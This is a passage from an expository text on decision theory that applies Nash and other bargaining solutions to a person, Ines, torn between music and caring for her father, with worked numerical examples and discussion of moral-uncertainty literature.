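Matveenko also describes a procedure that one person could carry out without pretending to be two. Ines starts with any lottery on the frontier and sets the weights from the rate at which music trades for care at that point. She then moves to the point on the frontier where the weighted gains are equal, and repeats both steps. If she starts with an even chance of the residency or full-time care, she reaches (6.43, 5.00) in one round. The procedure never converges on some curved frontiers. It is also only a way to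 calculate Nash's solution, so it gives her no new reason to accept that solution.

### What people choose as a compromise

People might intuitively favour the product even when no bargaining takes place. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked US adults to imagine that a local health department wanted their views on three proposals. Each proposal affected three equally large groups, for example by cutting the cost of a medical visit, and participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one case, one proposal saved the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and another saved each group 51 dollars. The first has the higher sum, at 203 against 153, but the product of the second is about 13 times as high.

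Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. Depending on the condition, they saw a chart whose area showed the sum, a chart whose volume showed the product, both charts, or neither. Each condition produced 216 responses to cases where the sum and the product favoured different proposals. The remaining responses went to the third proposal.

| Chart | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
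|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| Neither | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

The charts don't seem to have pushed people towards the product, since it did best when they saw the chart designed to illustrate the sum. The result without charts is less reliable, because when the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses in that condition picked it, not far above the third expected from guessing. The product also did better than a rule that favoured the worst-off group, and better than versions of the sum with a penalty for inequality, except at settings where those versions never disagreed with the product.

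These choices concerned groups of people, so participants may have wanted to be fair to each group, but Ines doesn't owe music that kind of fairness. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged participants to pick the more even proposal. Moore and colleagues suggest using their method to study conflicts within one person, such as wanting a burger while worrying about animal welfare, but they caution that the assumptions may not carry over.

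The experiment also doesn't test the features of Nash's rule that matter most for Ines. All three groups' gains were in the same units, so participants didn't have to combine scales they couldn't compare, and none of the proposals was a lottery. Participants could even have been adding utilities. If each extra dollar matters less than the last, saving everyone 51 dollars can have the higher total utility. If utility is the logarithm of the dollars saved, maximising total utility is the same as maximising the product of the savings.

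The ranking by product also depends on the baseline from which gains are measured. If every proposal saved each group another 50 dollars, the savings would be 51, 151 and 151 dollars under the first proposal and 101 dollars each under the second. The first would then have the higher product as well as the higher sum.

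## The disagreement point and the number of parties in one mind

So far, (0, 0) has only been an assumption about Ines's disagreement point. Music and care can't separate as two firms can, because both are ends of one person. If Ines reaches no compromise, she will still do something with her time, and nobody can apply Nash's rule without specifying what she would do.

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, describes a closer parallel. Two roommates share the only available flat in town and must agree on who cleans, when to play music and whom to invite. If they don't agree, they will still live together under some arrangement, but the facts of the case don't determine which one.

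Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that the choice of disagreement point affects the result in two ways. A compromise must give every end at least what it gets at that point, and an end that has little to gain from compromise is in a stronger position. Lotteries between the residency and full-time care illustrate the second effect. Each extra unit of music at the disagreement point adds half a unit of music to Nash's solution and takes away about 0.39 of a unit of care. Each extra unit of care at that point adds half a unit of care to the solution and takes away about 0.64 of a unit of music.

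Here are the results for several candidates, with equal powers. Where the chance of the residency is below 100 per cent, the remaining chance goes to full-time care.

| Disagreement point | Utilities there | Nash solution | Chance of the residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each end's worst result | (0, 0) | (6.43, 5.00) | 71% |
| A coin decides which end rules | (5, 5) | (5.71, 5.56) | 63% |
| Doing almost nothing | (2, 1) | (6.79, 4.72) | 75% |
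| Present habit | (6, 1) | (8.79, 3.17) | 98% |
| Each end's worst result, with the factory job on the list | (−30, 0) | (0, 10) | 0% |

### Each end's worst result

Among Ines's three offers, the worst result for music is 0, from full-time care, and the worst for care is 0, from the tour, so gains can be measured from (0, 0) using only the table of utilities. But adding option E, the factory job abroad at (−30, 0), lowers the worst result for music by 30. Full-time care then gives a gain of 30 for music and 10 for care, with a product of 300, while the residency's product is 39 × 3 = 117. Ines gives up music because of an offer that nobody would accept, just as she did when she equalised the ranges of her utilities.

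Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the disagreement point at each end's worst result on the Pareto frontier. That excludes the factory abroad and restores (0, 0) as the disagreement point, but it doesn't exclude the factory near home, at (−30, 10.1). Music's worst result on the frontier is then −30, and the solution is again full-time care.

This can happen even if care has much less power than music. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when a weak end wins outright in a choice between two options, one better for the weak end and the other better for the strong one. The weak end's option wins for certain if

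weak end's power ÷ strong end's power > (*a* ÷ *b*) × (*c* ÷ *d*),

where *a* is what the strong end loses by moving to the weak end's option, *b* is how far above the disagreement point the strong end still is after the move, *c* is how far above it the weak end then is, and *d* is what the weak end gains by the move.

The same test applies to the part of Ines's frontier between the residency and full-time care. In moving to full-time care, music loses 9 units and ends up 30 above the disagreement point set by the factory job abroad, while care gains 7 units and ends up 10 above it. The right-hand side is (9 ÷ 30) × (10 ÷ 7), or 3/7, so Ines gives up music whenever care has more than 30 per cent of the power. For her to do so when care has only 1 per cent, the factory job would have to be worth less than about −1,273 for music.

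This would be unsurprising in a negotiation, because a party with a terrible fallback has to accept almost anything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that this explanation won't reassure anyone who objects to a weak end determining the choice. They also think it unclear whether the condition holds in real cases like that of Heiyau, who has a small credence that insects can suffer.

### A random choice of which end rules

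Ines could instead suppose that, without a compromise, a coin toss would decide which end she pursues. Heads would send her on tour and tails would send her home, which puts the disagreement point at (5, 5). The factory job doesn't affect this point, because it isn't best for either end. If the tour and full-time care were her only offers, measuring from (5, 5) or from (0, 0) would lead to the same even lottery. With the residency also on offer, the two starting points lead to different results.

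Starting from (5, 5) also rules out taking the residency for certain, since it is worth only 3 for care and the coin toss would have given care 5. Oddly, the solution is still a lottery that gives Ines the residency 63 per cent of the time.

The chances need not be equal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt let each moral theory rule with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament whose delegates represent moral theories in proportion to credence. They favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If every delegate simply voted for their theory's top-ranked option, the result would be the random-ruler point.

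Ines has no credences to use as the chances, so she would have to choose each end's chance of ruling. The disagreement point is also undefined if several options are tied as best for one end but differ in how well they serve the others. For example, many jobs would let Ines never miss her father's birthday, and that wish doesn't determine which of them she would take if it ruled.

### Doing nothing

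Using "doing nothing" as the disagreement point requires specifying what Ines would do if she turned down all three offers. The result is (0, 0) only if she also gives up playing and helping her father. More plausibly, she would still play at home and ring him most days. If that is worth (2, 1), the solution shifts slightly towards music.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention a default in which the agent does whatever is best on non-moral grounds. For Ines, the equivalent would be to choose by something outside her two ends, such as pay. If the tour pays best, the disagreement point is (10, 0), which is on the frontier, and every other option is worse for music. Nash's rule therefore selects the tour, so pay determines the choice although it was supposed only to set the baseline.

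### Present habit

Suppose Ines currently plays in a theatre band and sees her father on Sundays, which is worth (6, 1). This is at least a real fallback, because her life will go on like this until she decides otherwise. With this as the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives the residency a probability of almost 1.

The compromise gives little to care because she has been giving little to it already. If she had been spending most of her time with her father, at (1, 6), the same three offers would lead to (3.07, 7.61). Someone who is reconsidering her life because she thinks she has neglected her father has good reason to reject a rule that gives care less because of that neglect.

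Bargaining theory gives another reason for doubt. According to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's *An outside option experiment* (1989), economists have often naively treated whatever a bargainer could get elsewhere as the disagreement point. A strategic analysis predicts that this outside option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would leave to take it, and their experiment supports the prediction.

If Ines's habit is an outside option and the disagreement point is (0, 0), the compromise is (6.43, 5.00), which serves both ends better than the habit does, so the habit makes no difference. If the theatre band were worth 7 for music, the compromise would have to give music 7 too, which would move it to (7.00, 4.56). If (7, 1) were the disagreement point instead, she would get the residency for certain.

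The right disagreement point depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses two models of alternating offers, one in which the bargainers dislike waiting and one in which they risk a breakdown in negotiations. Both models lead to Nash's solution, but only with the proper disagreement point. If Ines wants to settle because delay harms her, the natural point is the life she leads while she decides, which is her habit. If she wants to settle because her offers might lapse, it is whatever she would be left with afterwards, and by then the theatre band may have replaced her.

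*A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem* (Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator, 1977) separates the status quo from the threat point and makes the outcome depend on both, so Ines would have to justify two points instead of one. It also drops symmetry and arrives at a class of solutions with no simple formula.

### Deriving the point from the options

Vartiainen tries to do without an outside fact by choosing both the solution and the reference point from the feasible set, as the pair that maximizes the product of the gains. Vartiainen proves that no other method satisfies versions of Nash's four axioms adapted to pairs.

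For Ines's three offers, the method selects the residency with probability 1. The reference point is (8, 2), which corresponds to a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of the tour and a 20 per cent chance of full-time care. The residency gives each end one unit more than this lottery does. This result is attractive, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about what would happen without a compromise.

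But if the factory job abroad is added to the list, the product is highest with full-time care as the solution and the factory job as the reference point, so Ines gives up music again. Contraction consistency doesn't prevent this, because Vartiainen's version applies only when both the solution and the reference point remain available, and removing the factory job removes the reference point.

### Ainslie's account of what happens without a bargain

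Another approach derives the disagreement point from how the parties would resolve an open conflict, as in a model Sákovics helped to develop. Nash suggested in 1953 that each party might choose a threat to improve its position in the final bargain. Treutlein gives an example in which each player would get 3 without any bargain, but one of them gets only 2.5 when they bargain from their threats. Threats also require the parties to commit to carrying them out, which ends such as music and care can't do.

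In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006), the psychiatrist George Ainslie gives a more realistic account of conflict within one person. He compares the self to a marketplace instead of a hierarchy with an ego in charge. A plan made today succeeds only if the person is still motivated to carry it out when the time comes. Without some bargain between their successive motivational states, the person acts on whichever interest is strongest at the moment.

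Which interest is strongest changes over time because of how people discount delayed rewards. On Ainslie's account, a reward's value is roughly its size divided by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and Ines can either play a late gig on Saturday, worth 11, or stay fresh for a Sunday with her father, worth 20. On Wednesday she values the gig at 2.75 and the Sunday at 4, so she plans to skip the gig. On Saturday night she values them at 11 and 10, so she plays. If value fell by the same proportion with each day of delay, her preference would never reverse.

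She can protect her plan by deciding about several weekends together. On that same Saturday, three weekly gigs are worth 13.1 in total, and the three Sundays are worth 13.5. Ainslie cites an experiment by Kirby and Guastello in which students chose between a smaller sum immediately and a larger sum a week later, once a week for five weeks. They chose the larger sum substantially more often when they had to make all five choices in advance. Rats that chose for three trials at once showed a similar effect.

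Outside a laboratory, nothing forces Ines to decide about several weekends together. Ainslie thinks people do so anyway by treating each choice as a precedent. He illustrated this with a game for a conference audience, in which each person in turn could take a euro or give ten cents to everyone present, including themselves. No one could punish a player who took the euro, but each euro taken made the next players expect less cooperation and gave them less reason to cooperate. In the same way, if Ines skips one Sunday, she has grounds to expect to skip the next, and that expectation takes the place of retaliation. Ainslie's chapter *Sophisticated Bargaining among Internal Interests* (2001) concludes that the will is "a bargaining situation, not an organ".

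This gives Ines a fact about what would happen without an agreement, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought moral theories lacked. Suppose music is the stronger interest four-fifths of the time. If switching did no harm, the disagreement point would be (8, 2), and Nash's rule would select the residency for certain. But attending only some rehearsals is bad for her career, and unreliable help is bad for her father. If switching halves what each end gets, the disagreement point is (4, 1) and the Nash solution is (7.79, 3.94).

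Ainslie's bargainers, however, are successive states of one person, not final ends. These states share some goals and not others, and two of them can conflict over a single end. For example, tonight's jam session might spoil the practice Ines needs for next month's audition, even though she values both only as music. Using Ainslie's account to set the baseline would also favour whichever end offers the most immediate rewards. The account may well describe what Ines risks if she never settles the conflict between her ends, but a weakness for late gigs is a poor reason to give music a larger share of the compromise.

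### Counting the same end twice

Any random choice of ruler depends on the number of ends, and so does Nash's solution. Suppose Ines lists two ends where she previously listed one: she wants her father looked after, and she wants to be a good daughter. Both ends give her three offers the same utilities, so Nash's rule without powers now multiplies by care's gain twice. The product 9*t*(10 − 7*t*)² is highest when *t*, the chance of the residency, is 10/21, and the solution moves from (6.43, 5.00) to (4.29, 6.67). Under an equal-weight sum, listing care twice has the same effect as doubling the care column, so Ines gives up music for certain.

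If she also measures gains from the random-ruler point, the duplicate affects the result in two ways. It moves the disagreement point from (5, 5) to (3.33, 6.67), because each of the three listed ends now has a one-third chance of ruling. It also makes care's gain count twice in the Nash product, which is then largest at (3.65, 7.16).

Ines can undo the effect by dividing care's power between the copies. When the same gain is raised to two powers and the results are multiplied, the powers add, so giving music a power of 1/2 and each of the two copies of care 1/4 leads back to (6.43, 5.00). Dividing care's weight between the copies also undoes the effect on the weighted sum, and the residency wins again.

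Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proves that the solutions with unequal powers are exactly those that come from replicating the parties in a symmetric bargain. Doubling care's power therefore has the same effect as listing care twice. Ines can't work out how much power care deserves by counting her ends, because she would first have to know how many times to count care.

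Credences in moral theories avoid this problem because they must add up to 1, but judgements of importance don't have to add up to a fixed total. If Ines rates each item on her list separately, she may give 9 out of 10 to both looking after her father and being a good daughter, without noticing that she has rated the same thing twice.

### One wish to play games, or five

Dividing the power solves the problem only for exact copies. In one published example, someone wants to save the world and also to play video games. The first end has a power of 2/3 and the second 1/3. There are five equally likely kinds of world, and she has to plan before she learns which kind she is in. An hour spent trying to save the world does twice as much good in the second kind as in the first, three times as much in the third, and so on. Gains are measured from zero.

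Let *p*₁ to *p*₅ be the shares of her time that she spends on saving the world in each kind of world. If the wish to play games is a single end that cares only about total playing time, Nash's rule maximises

(*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅)² × (5 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ − *p*₃ − *p*₄ − *p*₅).

The best shares are (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so she plays games all the time in the two kinds of world where she can do the least good and never in the other three. This takes time from each end where the time would serve that end relatively little.

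This trade stops looking good if she finds herself in the fifth kind of world, where she never plays. She may want to play games in the world she is actually in, in which case playing in a world that might have existed does nothing to satisfy her. Before learning which world she is in, she might well prefer some games in most worlds to unlimited games in two.

On this view there are five games-ends, one for each kind of world, and each should get a fifth of the original power, or 1/15. The shares of her time spent saving the world become (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5). In the fourth kind of world, for example, games now get a quarter. Moving one percentage point of her time from games to saving the world would cut that games-end's gain by 4 per cent. It would raise the gain from saving the world by only 0.4 per cent, but that end has ten times as much power, so the two effects cancel out.

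Games have a total power of 1/3 in both versions, but dividing them into five ends lowers the gain from saving the world from 12 to 10 because the five ends rank the plans differently.

Ines could face a similar problem. Her father might recover next year or get worse, and she could plan to tour if he recovers and stay at home otherwise. If music is a single end, this plan may be an excellent bargain. But if she has a separate wish for music in her life even should he get worse, the plan does nothing to satisfy it.

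### Where one end stops and another begins

A natural way to test whether something is one end or two is to ask whether Ines would trade freely within it. If she doesn't mind whether she gives her father an hour of cooking or an hour of conversation, we have little reason to list them separately. If she insists on some of each, they might be two ends.

But they might also be one end with diminishing returns, so that the tenth hour of cooking matters less than the first. In the video-game example, a single games-end can produce exactly the same five shares as the local ones. This happens if its utility is the logarithm of playing time in each world and if, without a compromise, she would play for about 14 per cent of her time in every kind of world. How she divides her time wouldn't show which description is correct.

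Her reasons are more informative. If Ines wants to play chamber music and orchestral music only because both are music, she has one final end and two ways of serving it. If she would still want to play quartets with her friends after losing all interest in music, that wish is a separate end. This test requires her to imagine losing one interest while keeping the other, which is easier for music and friendship than for her father's welfare and being a good daughter. The last two ends give the same ranking of her present offers, but their rankings would differ if a professional carer could look after him better than she could.

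Ines can avoid the question for exact copies by giving power to the whole group of ends and then dividing it among them. The video-game example shows that this isn't enough when ends only partly overlap. Her own exchange rate, if she has one, would be more robust. As long as the care column already includes everything she values about looking after her father, relabelling part of that value as a separate end gives her no reason to change the rate.

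## Other rules: equal fractions, equal gains and separate budgets

If the promoter cancels the tour, Nash's solution from (0, 0) stays the same because Ines's lottery never included the tour, but the best-known alternative solution changes. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) kept three of Nash's axioms and replaced contraction consistency. Their solution is the frontier point where each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

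Ines could gain at most 10 units of music, by going on the tour, or 10 units of care, by staying at home. A lottery that gives her the residency with probability *t* and full-time care otherwise yields 9*t*/10 of the maximum music and (10 − 7*t*)/10 of the maximum care. These fractions are equal when *t* is 5/8, which gives her 5.625 units of each. Without the tour, the most music she could have is 9 units, so the fractions are equal when *t* is 10/17, and she gets about 5.29 units of music and 5.88 of care.

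### Equal fractions

The replacement axiom is monotonicity. Suppose new options raise or leave unchanged the most care Ines can combine with any given amount of music, while the most music she could have stays the same. She must then end up with at least as much care as before. The same holds with care and music swapped.

Nash's solution can violate this. If the residency were worth (7.5, 7.5), Nash's rule would select it with probability 1. Suppose the tour's promoter then offers to bring Ines's father along, which makes the tour worth (10, 7). Ines can now combine any amount of music with more care than before, yet Nash's rule selects the tour, and care drops from 7.5 to 7. The equal-fractions rule would give her 7.69 of each.

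The proof starts by dividing both of Ines's original columns by 10, which makes each maximum 1 and turns the equal-fraction point into (0.5625, 0.5625). Suppose she could have only that point, the two maxima, (0, 0) and lotteries among them. This set is unchanged when music and care are swapped, so symmetry and efficiency select (0.5625, 0.5625). Putting the residency back enlarges the set without raising either maximum, so by monotonicity neither end's value can fall below 0.5625. No feasible point gives both ends more, so the solution stays there.

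Like Nash's solution, Kalai and Smorodinsky's doesn't depend on the units of utility. In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch calls a rule "standard" if it is symmetric, doesn't depend on these units and never selects a point that every party could improve on. Nash's is the only standard rule that satisfies contraction consistency, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only one that satisfies monotonicity, so no standard rule satisfies both.

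Monotonicity makes sense for two people, because someone whose prospects improve can reasonably complain if she ends up with less. It is harder to see why Ines should insist on it. When her father can come on tour, she gives up half a unit of care for two and a half units of music, and she might be delighted. To get 7.69 of each instead, she would have to accept a 23 per cent chance of staying at home with no music.

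The dependence on an option she won't take is also awkward. As the tour gets better, the equal-fraction point moves towards music:

| Tour's value for music | Equal fractions | Nash |
|---|---|---|
| No tour | (5.29, 5.88) | (6.43, 5.00) |
| 10 | (5.63, 5.63) | (6.43, 5.00) |
| 12 | (6.21, 5.17) | (6.43, 5.00) |
| 12.86 | (6.43, 5.00) | (6.43, 5.00) |

At 12.86 the frontier is one straight line, and the two rules agree. Anyone who sympathises with Luce and Raiffa's point about levels of aspiration will like the middle column. But then Ines would have to change her plans on hearing that a tour she had already turned down had been cancelled.

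The rule does work better than Nash's when the disagreement point is bad. When the factory job abroad moves that point to (−30, 0), Nash's rule makes Ines give up music completely. Equal fractions give her (2.43, 8.11), which is still a large loss of music.

With three ends, the frontier may have no point where each end gets the same fraction of its maximum. Suppose Ines has two job offers in the city where her friends live. One is ideal for music and useless for care, and the other is the reverse. Friendship gets its maximum either way, while a coin toss gives music and care half of theirs. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai 1983) extends and modifies the rule for larger groups. A lexicographic maxmin rule raises the smallest fraction as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Here it selects the coin toss, and friendship keeps its maximum. Imai's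 axioms include a limited contraction consistency, under which removing unchosen options doesn't change the choice as long as each party's maximum stays the same.

### Equal gains

A simpler rule gives every end the same number of units. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, treats it as one of a family of rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed proportion.

In Ines's original units, equal gains and equal fractions both give (5.63, 5.63), but only because both of her columns run from 0 to 10. The table below compares the rules when the tour is no longer an option and when she doubles care's units. The care figures in the last column are converted back to the original units.

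| Rule | Three offers | No tour | Care's units doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6.43, 5.00) | (6.43, 5.00) | (6.43, 5.00) |
| Equal fractions | (5.63, 5.63) | (5.29, 5.88) | (5.63, 5.63) |
| Equal gains | (5.63, 5.63) | (5.63, 5.63) | (7.83, 3.91) |

Doubling the scale for care makes 3.91 of the old units count as 7.83, so the rule selects a point with more music and less care. Ines would reach the same point by keeping the old units and requiring two units of music for every unit of care, so choosing the units is the same decision as choosing a proportion.

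The equal-gains rule satisfies both contraction consistency and monotonicity, while neither Nash's solution nor equal fractions satisfies both. But its result depends on the units used to measure each end, so Ines would need an exchange rate between music and care. That is a serious drawback for her, because she turned to bargaining rules partly to avoid needing one. If she had an exchange rate, she could simply add music and care together. At one unit of music for one of care, the residency is worth 12 in total and the equal-gains lottery 11.25, so she would need a reason to give up three-quarters of a unit for equality between her ends.

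### A compromise from rankings alone

All these rules use utilities, but de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, model one person as two selves who bargain using only their rankings of the options. Each self scores an option by counting how many of the available options rank below it. The person then picks the option whose lower of the two scores is highest.

For music, the tour beats two options, the residency one and full-time care none. For care the order is reversed.

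| Option | Music's score | Care's score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Residency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full-time care | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The residency wins. The rule has several names in the literature, and "fallback bargaining" describes it best. Each side first insists on its favourite, then also accepts its second choice, its third and so on, until both accept the same option.

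De Clippel and Eliaz want to explain two well-known patterns in experiments. When people choose between two options that are each better in one respect, such as a flat near work and a flat near good schools, they usually split about equally. If the experimenter adds a third option that is worse in both respects than one of the two but not the other, the vast majority choose the option that beats it. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. If the third option is more extreme, so that one of the original two is in the middle, most people choose the middle one. This is the compromise effect. In a study by Itamar Simonson, the same people showed both effects to about the same degree.

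Fallback bargaining produces both. If Ines has only the tour and the residency to choose from, each option's lower score is 0, so they tie. Adding full-time care puts the residency in the middle of both rankings, and it wins. The tour and full-time care also tie when they are the only options. If Ines is then offered a second tour that is slightly worse than the first for both ends, but still better for music than full-time care, the first tour beats at least one option on each ranking and wins.

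De Clippel and Eliaz prove that this is the only rule that produces both effects and satisfies certain properties of consistency, symmetry and immunity to framing. They also show how much an observer could infer about the two rankings from choices. If Ines picks one of two options outright, both selves must prefer it, since any disagreement produces a tie. If every pair among three options ties, but she picks one when offered all three, that option lies between the other two on both rankings. The observer can never tell which ranking belongs to which self.

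As advice, the rule has the same fault as the Borda count, because a promoter could get Ines to sign by adding tours that nobody wants. Suppose the promoter offers her two more, worth (9.5, −1) and (9.4, −2). Both are worse than the original tour for music and for care. Yet the original tour's scores rise to 4 and 2, the residency's are 1 and 3, and Ines goes on tour.

The rule also ignores how large the gains and losses are. If the residency were worth only (0.1, 0.1), it would still be in the middle of both rankings and win, although a coin toss between the other two offers is far better for both ends. Fallback bargaining is a plausible account of what people do when they can't weigh one consideration against another. But Ines has little reason to use it if she knows more about her options than how they rank.

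### Giving each end a budget

Ines could divide her money or time between her ends instead of combining judgements about whole options. She would use each share in the way that best serves its end, and could then look for trades between the shares that serve both ends better.

This idea comes from work on moral uncertainty. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, divides a person's money and time among imaginary representatives of moral theories, in proportion to her credence in each theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop this into a "moral marketplace". Their character Jane can't decide between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split her donations in line with her credences, and the marketplace produces that split because neither representative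 would gain from a trade.

In another of their cases, trade changes the result. Jane is torn equally between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is wrong. If each theory's representative spends half of her savings on its favourite charity, one pays for extra births, the other prevents the same number, and the money achieves nothing on either theory. Mosquito nets do some good on both theories, so the representatives agree to spend all the savings on them.

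Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* extends the idea to working life. In one example, Kathleen has some credence in a theory that favours global health and some in one that favours future generations. If the second theory favours her doing research on climate change and the first mainly favours her donating money, the theories' representatives can trade her working hours for her wages.

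Ines could do something similar with her ends, without deciding how much music is worth in units of care. Suppose she has ten free evenings and €1,000 to spare each month. For music, an evening is worth 3 and €100 is worth 1. For care, an evening is worth 1 and €100 is worth 2, because it pays for a good carer. If each end gets half of everything, music gets 20 and care gets 15. If she then swaps music's €500 for care's five evenings, music gets 30 and care gets 20.

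In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who were studying betting pools, published a result that links such budgets to Nash's product. If every trader has the same amount of money and prices settle where all the goods sell, the outcome maximises the product of the traders' utilities. With unequal budgets, it maximises a weighted product, in which each trader's utility is raised to the power of its share of the money. In Ines's example, an evening would cost the same as €100, and the product would rise from 300 before the swap to 600, the highest possible.

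The result requires that the goods be divisible, that each trader benefit only from its own purchases, and that no trader be big enough to manipulate the prices. A trader's utility must also be zero when it has nothing and double when its goods double. Eisenberg and Gale assumed that utilities were simple sums, as in the example, and Eisenberg later relaxed this. Diminishing returns can violate the doubling condition, since a tenth evening of practice usually adds less than the first. Ines's three job offers violate the first two conditions, because she can't split a residency and it serves both of her ends at once.

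Equal budgets also have a claim to fairness in ordinary markets. According to Bade and Segal-Halevi, Duncan Foley showed in 1967 that, under mild conditions, when people trade from equal budgets, nobody ends up preferring someone else's goods to their own. This test also makes sense for ends, even though they can't envy each other. In the example, care's €1,000 would be worth only 10 to music, while the evenings are worth 30 to it.

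Bade and Segal-Halevi show that this fails when members of the same party disagree. Suppose one family wants only to give to charity, another wants only modern art, and a third has members of both kinds. The third family must spend as much on charity as the first and as much on art as the second if none of its members are to feel envy, so it needs a bigger budget. An equal share would cause the same problem for an end that is really two wishes, such as wanting her father to be healthy and wanting him to have company.

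### Budgets of probability

For choices that Ines can't divide, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery to pick which theory's representative decides. Each representative's chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that theory, and the representatives can make contracts with each other before the draw.

If music and care each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, Ines starts from the random-ruler point, (5, 5). Suppose each end has a trader. Music's trader could promise to choose the residency instead of the tour if music wins. Since music wins half the time, this lowers music's expected value by 0.5 and raises care's by 1.5. In return, care's trader could promise that, if care wins, it will choose the residency with probability *q* instead of full-time care. That raises music's expected value by 4.5*q* and lowers care's by 3.5*q*.

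Music breaks even when *q* is 1/9, and care when *q* is 3/7. Any *q* between these values leaves both ends better off than the bare lottery, so trade can finish anywhere on the frontier from (5, 6.11) to (6.43, 5). Choosing a point in that range requires another rule. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's, which gives (5.71, 5.56). Lloyd uses Position Maximin instead, because he wants to include theories that don't rank lotteries by expected utility. Some ends might also need such a rule, if they imply no definite attitude to risk.

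Some people will object to settling such choices by lottery. For example, a person who gives 10 per cent credence to a theory on which she should push a man in front of a trolley would have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They offer an alternative in which the agent does whatever the lottery would be most likely to select after any contracts.

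Every possible trade gives the residency a chance of between 5/9 and 5/7, so Ines would take it for certain. The definite answer is welcome, but care's trader would never have agreed to it, because a certain residency is worse for care than the bare lottery.

### Where the shares come from

The main weakness of the budget approach is that it takes the shares as given. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that their theory "builds in" proportional shares as the default. It assumes that 60 per cent credence should bring 60 per cent of the money, and then works out which trades would follow. We might hope that an account of how to combine theories would also explain why the shares should match the credences.

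Under moral uncertainty, credences at least offer a natural set of shares, but for Ines's ends an equal split is no better supported than equal weights on the columns. Lloyd compares moral uncertainty to scarcity in an economy, where property rights settle who can use what and trade then makes everyone better off. This motivation is also weaker for Ines, because property rights protect people from each other and all of her evenings are already hers.

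She would also have to decide what to divide, which can matter a great deal. Lloyd describes a banker with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. If she divides her money by credence, global health gets 60 per cent. Suppose instead that the theories bargain using Nash's rule, with credences as powers, and that if they fail to agree, a lottery gives all the money to one of them, with a 60 per cent chance for the first and 40 per cent for the second. Suppose also that the first theory is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of its share. It would accept a certain 36 per cent of the money instead of the lottery, which weakens its bargaining position, and it gets only about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less because it is averse to risk.

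Splitting things can also ignore how much is at stake on each view. Plant imagines someone who is 40 per cent confident that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and otherwise thinks it permissible. Ordering 60 per cent of a steak and 40 per cent of a salad would be a silly compromise, since it is still seriously wrong on the first view and hardly better than a salad on the second. Plant would rather follow the vegetarian view for this meal in return for a concession to the other view elsewhere. Such a trade takes the stakes into account, but it is possible only when there is more than one thing to trade.

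### When both selves value the same things

A small budget can be worthless if both parties want some of everything. In *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025), a planner called Ego divides a person's money between an impulsive self, Hot, and a more prudent one, Cold. Hot and Cold share a body, so each benefits from whatever either buys. Both like ordinary goods and a temptation good such as chocolate, but Hot cares more about the chocolate.

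In their worked example, Hot would spend 70 per cent of the money on chocolate if it controlled all of it, and Cold would spend 40 per cent. If Ego gives them half each, Hot buys only chocolate and Cold buys none, because each relies on the other to buy the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, Ego always chooses a division that makes both selves specialise like this. The combined purchases are still a compromise between what the two selves would have chosen alone.

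If Cold gets only 20 per cent, it spends all of it on ordinary goods. Hot then cuts its spending on those goods from 30 per cent of the total to 10, so Cold's budget makes no difference and the person ends up with exactly the mixture Hot wanted. As Ines has described them, music and care don't overlap in this way, but music and friendship might if her friends play quartets. Giving friendship a small share of her evenings would make no difference if she counted those evenings as practice and cut back on quartets in the evenings set aside for music.

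The model doesn't specify how Ego should divide the money either. Ego maximises a weighted average of the two selves' utilities, so it needs weights before it can set the budgets. Liu and colleagues point out that some division produces the Nash solution, but Ego would have to want that solution already.

### Whether ends can have claims to fairness

Equal fractions, equal gains and equal budgets appeal mostly because they sound fair. The economist Saglam credits John Rawls with recommending the equal-gains solution in 1971, though Rawls's own principle concerned goods such as income and opportunity, not utilities. But Rawls's best-known argument against utilitarianism does not support equality between Ines's ends, because he thought it reasonable for one person to accept a loss for a greater gain. He argued that utilitarians wrongly extend this reasoning to a society, where the people who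 lose may not be the ones who gain. Robert Nozick made much the same point, noting that we put up with the dentist to avoid worse pain later.

On this view, summing suits Ines's case. If she gives up some music and gets more care, the loss and the gain are both hers, so nobody is sacrificed for anybody else.

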